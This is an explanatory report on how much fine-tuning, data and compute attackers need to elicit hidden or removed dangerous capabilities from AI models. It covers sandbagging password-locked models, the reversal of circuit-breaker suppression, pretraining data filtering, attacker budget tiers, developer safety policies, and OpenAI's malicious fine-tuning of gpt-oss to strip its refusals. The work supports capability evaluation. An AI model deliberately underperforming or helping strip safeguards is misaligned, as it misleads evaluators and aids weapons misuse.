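Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple choice, which makes them quick to score but easier to pass without the skill. With four options, a model that guesses every answer gets 25%, and one that knows about 47% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 60%. Fine-tuning can add other shortcuts. If the correct option tends to be the longest, a few hundred examples may teach the model to pick long answers. Testers can check for this by training and testing a copy of the model on the answer options alone, since any score above 25% must then come from clues in the options.

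A model can also gain points just by learning how to present its answers. Hossain and colleagues found that one defended model left out the letter of its chosen option in 22% of its responses, so the scoring program marked them wrong. When they had another model grade the content, the score rose from 18% to 24%. Fine-tuning that only fixed this habit would raise the original score without improving the skill being tested. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, because models pick up a format quickly and the early gains can hide how slowly the skill is improving.

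Even a well-made test is a proxy, because testers can't measure the harm itself. For example, they use troubleshooting questions to estimate how much a model could help someone in a laboratory, but that person would also need equipment, materials and manual skill. TamperBench's harm score is higher for answers that are specific and convincing, so a confident wrong answer can score high. Scores also depend on the grader. One Llama model's average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with one automatic grader and 0.76 with another.

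Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because it can raise a model's score on the proxy without equally improving the ability the proxy is meant to measure. Before training, a model that answers troubleshooting questions well probably understands experiments fairly well in general. After training on 2,000 such questions, it may have become good at that kind of question and little else. One check is to give the trained model a related task that it didn't practise, such as finding the mistake in a long written plan for an experiment. If its score on the questions triples and its performance on the plans doesn't change, 2,000 examples are enough to pass the test, but it's still unknown how many would make the model useful to an attacker.

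## How much data has it taken in experiments so far?

The amount of data depends mostly on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Researchers have brought back deliberately hidden skills with between one and a few hundred examples, and have needed at most a few hundred training steps to undo attempts to suppress a model's knowledge. Teaching a model knowledge that developers kept out of pre-training has usually taken far more text, sometimes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, but even then the computing cost less than $200.

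### Skills hidden on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gave some of the first clear figures, because the researchers knew how well each model performed with the password and could use that as the target. They locked models with about 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned them without the password on 1 to 512 correct answers, or up to about 4,000 for a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

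In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) reported that eight examples restored most of the hidden performance in mathematics, while the general-knowledge test took a few hundred. Krasheninnikov attributes the difference to format, since a multiple-choice answer gives the model about one token to learn from and a worked solution gives it many. If a solution runs to 300 tokens, eight of them contain 2,400 tokens, which is more than a few hundred single-letter answers contain. By that count the mathematics took more data, so budgets measured in examples are hard to compare across tasks.

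The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from an older, weaker Llama model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below their hidden level, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. An attacker with eight good answers may therefore recover more of the hidden capability than one with thousands of mediocre answers.

One reinforcement learning method ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts (32,000 in total) and retrained the model on the best attempts from each round. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability when the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward.

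These figures may be too low, because the researchers added the lock at the end, by fine-tuning, and a late change may be easy to reverse. They checked this on a toy task with tiny models of 18 million weights, some of which had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples as unlocking the others. That is still a small number, but it suggests that a skill that ordinary training has left hidden may take more than eight examples to unlock.

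Later work mostly agrees with the 2024 results. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues used a single demonstration to unlock models with 70 billion weights, ten times as many as in the 2024 work. Some newer methods don't retrain the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes one that changes a model's internal signals as it runs. It matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% of the hidden performance in one case but only 44% in another.

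Existing methods don't always recover all of a model's hidden skills, though. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal signals when they answer honestly and when they underperform on purpose. They used the differences to recover hidden skills better than existing methods, including some that change a model's weights.

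### Knowledge suppressed after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains small LoRA additions that scramble the internal signals a model produces when it processes hazardous text but leave its signals for ordinary text unchanged. The treated model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject.

The knowledge usually comes back quickly. *Deep Ignorance* reviews about ten earlier papers and concludes that attackers can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. In that paper's own experiments, a step covers 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each, so 300 steps come to about 10 million tokens. Training a 7-billion-weight model on that many tokens would cost less than a dollar in computing. Safeguards that protect refusals weaken similarly. *A Few Steps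 Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 72 training runs, and the model was more harmful at the end of every run than at the start.

Fine-tuning can undo suppression without any hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* reports that when models whose knowledge had been suppressed with circuit breaking were fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the suppression quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught specialist virology, so the models must still have had the knowledge. The same training did not teach virology to models that had never seen the specialist material.

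This gives testers a partial way to distinguish latent knowledge from taught knowledge. If a model's score on a dangerous subject rises sharply after training on unrelated text, the model probably knew the subject already. A flat score is much weaker evidence that the model didn't know it, because training password-locked models on subjects outside the lock did little to unlock them, even though they had the locked skills.

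### Knowledge kept out of pre-training

A developer can instead filter hazardous text out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested how robust this method is by pre-training several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Each version trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were rich in scientific text and instruction-following examples.

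The researchers used two main filters, both of which flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage and 9% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the hazardous subjects, and removed only those the classifier rejected, about 5% of the documents in that stage. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and together with a method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training to make the suppression harder to undo.

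To measure the result, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options, and its answer is whichever of the four the model assigns the highest probability. Chance is 25% on both versions.

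| Model, before any attack | Options shown | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% |

The filters barely affected general knowledge, but they might have removed text that teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. This suggests that the filtered model really lacked the knowledge.

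The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 24,453 research papers about the filtered subjects. Each run made two passes through the papers, which took up to 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens. They attacked each model four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA, and plotted the average score during training.

The paper reports that the filtered models "resist" up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. "Resist" here means that the filtered models regained the lost score slowly, not that they stopped learning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment as showing that training for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, recovers the lost performance.

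On that reading, the smallest sufficient budget for this model and test is at most 305 million tokens, and it could be much smaller. The published curves average four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. The attacks also used raw papers, and the model might learn faster from questions with worked answers on the same material. The researchers think other attacks would probably do better than theirs.

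### What the attack cost

The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. That is 34 chip-hours, or $170 at the $5 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four runs, and estimate that a single run that adjusts all the weights takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50.

The arithmetic supports these figures. Training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per weight for each token. A chip running at 40% of its peak would need about 9 hours for one run, and four runs would take 35 chip-hours. Even if each attack took the full 17 hours, it would cost only $170.

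Computing was too cheap to protect these models, and collecting the data cost far more. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, more than a thousand times the chip rental. Some of that money paid for writing the test, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets were already published. But an attacker who wanted genuinely dangerous know-how might find no such collection to download. According to *Deep Ignorance*, researchers don't yet understand well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how effective it is for training.

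The other barrier was how slowly the model learned. It took two passes through about 150 million tokens (over 110 million words) of relevant text to close a gap of around ten points on a four-option test. An attacker with 1% of those papers would probably have fallen well short, and renting more chips wouldn't have helped much. Still, the 305 million tokens in those two passes were under 0.06% of what the model had already processed in pre-training.

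Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in 2026, also takes orders of magnitude more compute to undo than suppression after training. The protection seems to apply only to precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also used 3,900 examples of harmful answers to attack a small model that another team had pre-trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain than an unfiltered model. A model doesn't need many rare facts to be abusive or to try to fulfil a harmful request, so the filter had less to withhold.

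### Putting the missing text in the prompt

An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing text in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered subjects, using another model to write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupts a model's use of hazardous text in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. None of the defences held against fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstract.

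This is a problem for any measure that counts only training. A model might need 305 million tokens of fine-tuning to answer a set of questions unaided, but none if it is given the right paper. Reporting only the first figure would make the model look much safer than it is. Testers should let the model search whatever documents the attacker could find, both before and after fine-tuning, and count those documents as part of the data budget.

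The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract. An attacker who had the abstract would hardly have needed the model. The researchers make a similar point about search tools, which people can use themselves. A model would add more if it could combine many documents or apply them to a new problem, which this test didn't measure. In the troubleshooting case, a manual in the prompt might supply a missing fact, but the model would still have to work out which fact explains the failure.

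### Biology models with withheld data

Some biology models process genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their makers often leave viral sequences out of the training data to limit misuse. For example, Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, was not trained on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Since 2025, three studies have measured how much retraining it takes to reverse this kind of filtering.

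Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2. Their first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. In two tests, with about 2,600 and about 17,000 training sequences, the model's perplexity on closely related sequences it hadn't seen fell within 50 steps to the level of ordinary, unfiltered material. That took 0.72 H100-hours, or about $2 at the late November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour.

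More distant relatives were harder. In one test, 1,000 steps cut perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The researchers also measured how well the model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). After 2,000 steps, the average score had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. This took 28.9 H100-hours and cost about $85. The new score was still low, but it was approaching that of a protein model whose makers hadn't filtered out the viruses.

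With much less data, the gains were smaller. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained the same version of Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes. Median perplexity on those genomes fell from 3.84 to 2.16, but on 12 genomes the model hadn't seen it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, so much of the improvement was probably memorisation. A control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the unseen genomes, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. On a separate prediction task, the model retrained on the 110 genomes scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and a specialised tool scores 0.8.

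Neither team had a copy of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, so they couldn't say exactly how much the filtering had lowered performance. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training protein models both with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In the largest model, filtering lowered the match with laboratory results on viral proteins by 0.124. They then trained the filtered models on the withheld sequences until these models performed as well as the unfiltered ones. This took at most 1.4 billion tokens at every size and, for the largest model, no more than $79 of computing at $4 an hour. They pre-trained only one model of each kind, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

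A budget of 1.4 billion tokens is more than four times the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, yet it may be much easier to obtain. Most of the relevant protein data is public and needs little work before training, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding it from their estimate. Two thousand expert-written answers might be harder to get than a billion tokens from a public database, so a data budget has to specify the kind of data as well as the amount.

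### How comparable are these results?

Some of the difference between eight examples and hundreds of millions of tokens must come from the tasks and the form of the data, rather than from prior learning. The password-locked models trained on correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, often going over the same few examples many times. The filtered language models trained on raw research papers and were tested mostly on recall of facts.

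The best comparison comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which attacked suppressed and filtered models of the same size with the same papers and scored them on the same questions. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long. This is good evidence that what a model has already learned makes a large difference, though the difference is far smaller than the factor of many thousands that the raw figures suggest.

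Proxy questions add another uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing deliberately false biology documents into the final stage of pre-training, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Training on real papers could raise scores in the same way.

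The models were also small, and weak for their size. The unfiltered model answered 43% of the harder question set correctly, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and far more pre-training, answered 65%. A model with a better grasp of general biology might need fewer papers to learn what was filtered out. The attacks on filtered models relied on further training on the kind of text that had been withheld. None used reinforcement learning, and none tried to teach a practical skill that the model lacked, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, which takes judgement as well as facts.

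## How large a budget should be assumed for each kind of attacker?

A specialist working alone might need six months to write 2,000 training examples, while a government laboratory could assign a dozen people and finish in two weeks. Evaluators therefore have to describe an attacker first, and then work out what training that attacker could carry out. For the description, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that evaluators state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attackers are, from novices to advanced hacking groups.

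### From a description to a training budget

Money is the easiest resource to convert into a training budget. At the late November price of $2.95 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 for 339 hours, enough for one pass over more than a billion tokens with a 70-billion-weight model. The same $1,000 buys only 20 good examples from a specialist who charges $100 an hour and writes two in that time. The specialist's rates are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out examples written by other AI models, which may be much cheaper. The attacker also has to pay for the rest of the attack, so only part of the money is available for training.

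The number of examples an attacker can get is roughly a sum:

data budget = ready-made examples + examples the attacker can write + examples the attacker can buy

An attacker's supply of ready-made examples depends on what data they can access. Anyone can download public protein sequences, but only a state is likely to have decades of unpublished records from its own weapons laboratories. Writing new examples takes subject expertise and time. At two examples an hour, one person working full time would need 25 weeks to write 2,000.

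The need for secrecy mostly limits what an attacker can buy. Someone planning an attack can't openly advertise for specialists in a dangerous subject, but can more easily hire people for work that looks harmless, such as writing up common laboratory mistakes.

An attacker's machine-learning skill determines how much the model learns from a given set of examples. Testers can represent this skill by restricting their own methods. They might use a published program with its default settings to represent a novice, search over 40 settings to represent a competent engineer, and use any method they can invent to represent a state. Each choice produces its own learning curve, so the same model can have a different B* for different attackers.

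### RAND's five classes

The best-known scale of attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the same definitions to study the theft of training methods:

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
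|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
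| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an exception within OC3 because they have much less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access to the company's systems.

RAND built the scale to help AI companies decide how well to protect their weights. Each class has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 can probably stop OC3 attackers. This helps an evaluator judge who might get hold of a closed model, but not what they could teach it.

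One reason is that the definitions count expertise in breaking into organisations, such as information security and intelligence gathering, but not expertise in machine learning or biology. The budget also pays for stealing the model, which is unnecessary if its weights are open, and fine-tuning would be an additional cost.

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that it simplifies these into one scale, where each class can do everything the classes below it can. The ability to produce training data doesn't follow the same order. A virologist with no hacking skills would fall into OC1, but could write examples that a ransomware gang in OC3 could not.

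The sums are least informative for states. RAND points out that a state with existing infrastructure can run one more operation for much less than the full cost of developing the capability. The same is probably true of training data, because a state weapons programme may have paid for the relevant experiments long ago.

### What companies assume

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required stronger protections for a model that had certain dangerous capabilities, or could gain them through extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work included fine-tuning, tools and prompting. Anthropic thought this budget would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's refusals, so it didn't treat refusals as evidence that a model was below the threshold.

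A fixed percentage is easy to apply, because anyone who knows the training cost can work out the allowance. But the allowance rises with the developer's spending, which has little to do with what an attacker can afford. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the training compute is worth about $42,000, whereas 1% of the reported cost of Google's Gemini Ultra is nearly $2 million.

Anthropic dropped the rule in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and describes the old figure as 1% of compute. If the allowance covered only compute, it left out expert-written examples, which usually cost more than the compute.

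The replacement required testers to match the efforts that adversaries were likely to make. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to consider fine-tuning and other techniques that a "moderately resourced group" could use, meaning techniques that didn't need confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. This requirement is much closer to what matters for misuse, but it is harder for an outsider to check because Anthropic didn't define a realistic attacker by a sum of money, a team size or a number of examples.

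Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, describes some attackers in more detail but doesn't specify how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. A fine-tuning test on a novice's budget would be relevant to the first threshold, but that budget would be far too small for the second.

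OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that testing should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from the model, for example by including fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights. Its thresholds for biology and chemistry distinguish experts from novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as the EU's Code of Practice, adds small organisations as a category for cyberattacks. Neither framework assigns training budgets to these categories, although OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss.

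An attacker would need little hacking skill to use a model that reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber, but would still need data, money and knowledge of machine learning to train a weaker model up to that level. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out capabilities at this level in its forthcoming model Astra.

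Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't specify an attacker in its cyber threshold. Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than its own testers do, and says its evaluations therefore have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than Google itself.

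Google also judges that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be a substantial threat to its weights at the OC3 level. This is plausible, and it means attackers with small training budgets would probably get a closed model's weights only if someone else leaked them.

### One result, four verdicts

In the troubleshooting case, suppose testers search over training settings and confirm that 840 expert-written examples are enough to bring the model to the required 50 correct answers. The table compares this result with the data budgets of four attackers. The total budgets are RAND's upper limits for OC1 to OC4, used here only to give a sense of scale. All other figures are illustrative.

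| Attacker tier | Total budget | Source of examples | Data budget (illustrative) | Can they reach 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $1,000 | Spends everything on examples at $50 each | 20 examples | No |
| Lone specialist | $10,000 | Writes them in 300 hours of spare time | 600 examples | Possibly |
| Organised group | $1 million | Spends $100,000 on hired specialists | 2,000 examples | Yes |
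| State programme | $10 million | Has 25 specialists write for a year | 100,000 examples | Yes |

The novice has far too few examples, and might need more than 840 anyway if limited to default settings. The specialist is a borderline case. One of the earlier runs scored above 50 with 500 examples, so someone with 600 and the patience to repeat the training might succeed. The organised group can get enough examples to reach about 60. The state programme can easily reach the required score, but it has 25 specialists on staff and so has less use for a model that troubleshoots experiments.

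This could reassure a developer worried only about novices, but not one worried about organised groups. All four attackers could teach the model the skill if 15 examples were enough, but only the state could if it took 50,000.

The number of attackers in each tier also matters. RAND's feasibility scores for break-ins are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when many people try. Suppose 1,000 novices each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a suitable data set that someone has left online. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Finding that the typical novice would fail is therefore weak reassurance if there are a great many novices.

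### Sharing retrained models

A novice doesn't have to do the training if someone more capable has already done it and put the model online. That person may mean no harm. For example, a university group could spend a grant on 2,000 troubleshooting examples and publish the resulting model to help students. The novice in the table would then only need to download it and find a computer that could run it.

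For an open-weight model, the novice's budget should therefore include any training that someone else is likely to do and share. The limit is the largest budget that someone willing to publish the trained model would use. This need not be as large as a state's budget, since states and criminal groups have good reasons to keep their models private. The limit could be high for a skill with many legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting. It is probably much lower for a skill that is useful mainly for weapons, because fewer people would have an innocent reason to train and publish the model.

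### When the testers are stronger or weaker than the attacker

A company's own engineers know the model well and may have training methods that nobody outside has. They might need 840 examples where a novice would need several thousand, so their result would make the model look more dangerous in a novice's hands than it is. Anthropic's 2025 focus on widely accessible techniques reduces this problem.

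Testers can also be weaker than the attackers they represent. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. For some subjects, company testers can't match a state. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development can't be studied fully outside a classified setting.

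In the Redwood Research post, Clymer replies by comparing the two sides' labour and skills directly. The post's example of 100 full-time contractors can be compared with RAND's classes. At 2,000 hours each, the contractors would work 200,000 hours a year. An OC3 operation, with ten people working for six months, takes about 10,000 hours, so the contractors work twenty times as many. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, takes the same number of hours as the contractors.

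That advantage disappears if the contractors divide the year equally among 20 dangerous skills, because they then spend 10,000 hours on each, no more than one OC3 group that concentrates on one skill. Hours are also a poor substitute for expertise, since 100 software engineers may not be able to write one good example about a failed virology experiment. The comparison is most convincing when the testers include subject specialists and report how long they spent on each skill.

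### Budgets go out of date

As training methods improve, an attacker may be able to do more with the same money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, training that costs $8,000 when a developer releases a model would cost $1,000 two years later, within the budget of an OC1 attacker. The figure is for language models in general, and fine-tuning for a particular skill could improve faster or more slowly.

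The amount of data an attacker needs is harder to forecast. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for how much the improvements helped. The policy also included some safety margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the months after testing, though Anthropic said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

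Attackers can also progress suddenly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked training methods could save adversaries years of work, and that a conversation can be enough to leak them. A technique that testers leave out because it is confidential may become public before they next test the model.

Periodic retesting, which Clymer also suggests, is one way to deal with this. Anthropic originally tested every three months but moved to six because the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its 2026 policy calls for a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

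Testers also need a margin to cover the time until the next test. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of examples needed for troubleshooting halves every year. After six months, it would fall from 840 to about 594, and the specialist with 600 examples would have enough. A developer that retests every six months should therefore already count the specialist as able to teach the model this skill.

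Retesting is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If a closed model becomes too easy to teach, the developer can tighten security, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw the model. The developer can't recall open weights, so the margin at release has to last as long as people might use the model. If the number of examples required kept halving every year, it would fall to 105 after three years and about 26 after five, close to the 20 that the novice in the table could buy. By then, newer open-weight models might be able to troubleshoot without extra training, in which case the old model would add little risk.

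## What happened when a developer trained its own model as a well-funded attacker would?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It calls this malicious fine-tuning and reports the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The training clearly raised the model's biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing questions and could search the web. The hacking scores barely changed. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below its "High" threshold in both areas, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

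### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has strong technical skills, knows machine learning well, and has the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect training data in the dangerous subject and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars, but doesn't have the expertise or computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

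A seven-figure budget is generous. At $2.95 an hour, $1 million rents an H100 for 339,000 hours, which is 16% of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b, compared with the 1% in Anthropic's old rule. The whole original training run would cost about $6.2 million at that price, which is also within the seven-figure range.

To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because the model was far from the "High" threshold for that risk and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

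### The training

The researchers first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero. With mild tuning of the settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while working through a problem. The training data combined public sets of biology questions with OpenAI's own material, some of it written with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They say that building some of these data sets probably took more expertise than a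 novice has.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. They trained it on challenges of high school, collegiate or unclassified difficulty and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

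### Results in biology

The four main biology tests each had a human benchmark, and OpenAI's model card gives the scores:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form risk questions | Detailed written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that people mostly learn through practice or contacts | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
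| ProtocolQA | Fixing a serious error in a published protocol | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing an error in an unpublished protocol that an expert has used | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

A "strong individual" here is someone at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. The largest jump came on the long-form questions. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, so the jump mainly measures how well the refusal training had worked.

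ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are close to the hypothetical troubleshooting test, and the attack did not reach the required score on either. After training on data made to teach protocol debugging, the model was still worse at it than experts.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below "High". The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average the two models performed about equally.

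OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk, meaning what the release would add to the risk from open-weight models people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger than those models, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. On most of OpenAI's own tests, though, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk more convincing.

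Two of the competing open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio to include them. The result of a comparison with the best available open models can therefore change within weeks.

### Results in cybersecurity

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

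The researchers also tested the models on five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps to complete an attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and OpenAI expected a security professional could solve them all. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies some success with hints, whereas the model card reports none.

The researchers also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and separately had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that with retries alone, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

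### Why biology improved and hacking didn't

OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing the model's refusals and to browsing. Neither improved hacking much. The original model never refused the cyber tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful by browsing only 4% of the time.

The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These problems had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to carry out long tasks, so it is not surprising that 264 more exercises made little difference.

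This suggests that a modest data set can quickly change whether a model answers and whether it looks things up. It does much less to improve broad abilities that a long task requires at every step, such as planning and persistence. It may also be too small to teach the judgement that protocol debugging requires, although in that case the study can't separate the effects of the data set's size and quality.

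The study is weaker evidence that these skills are hard to teach. The developer didn't train on increasing amounts of data, so the study provides no learning curve. The cyber model was also trained mostly on challenges easier than those in the final test. An attacker with 5,000 professional-level challenges might have done better, and the margins of error on the cyber tests were wide enough to hide a small gain.

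The biology result also does not show that the training taught the model much biology, because removing refusals revealed knowledge it already had and browsing let it look up facts.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to criticise the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. It saw an early draft and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

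METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent:

- check that ProtocolQA was measuring performance correctly
- train on biology data more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores change when the model gets more computing time per question
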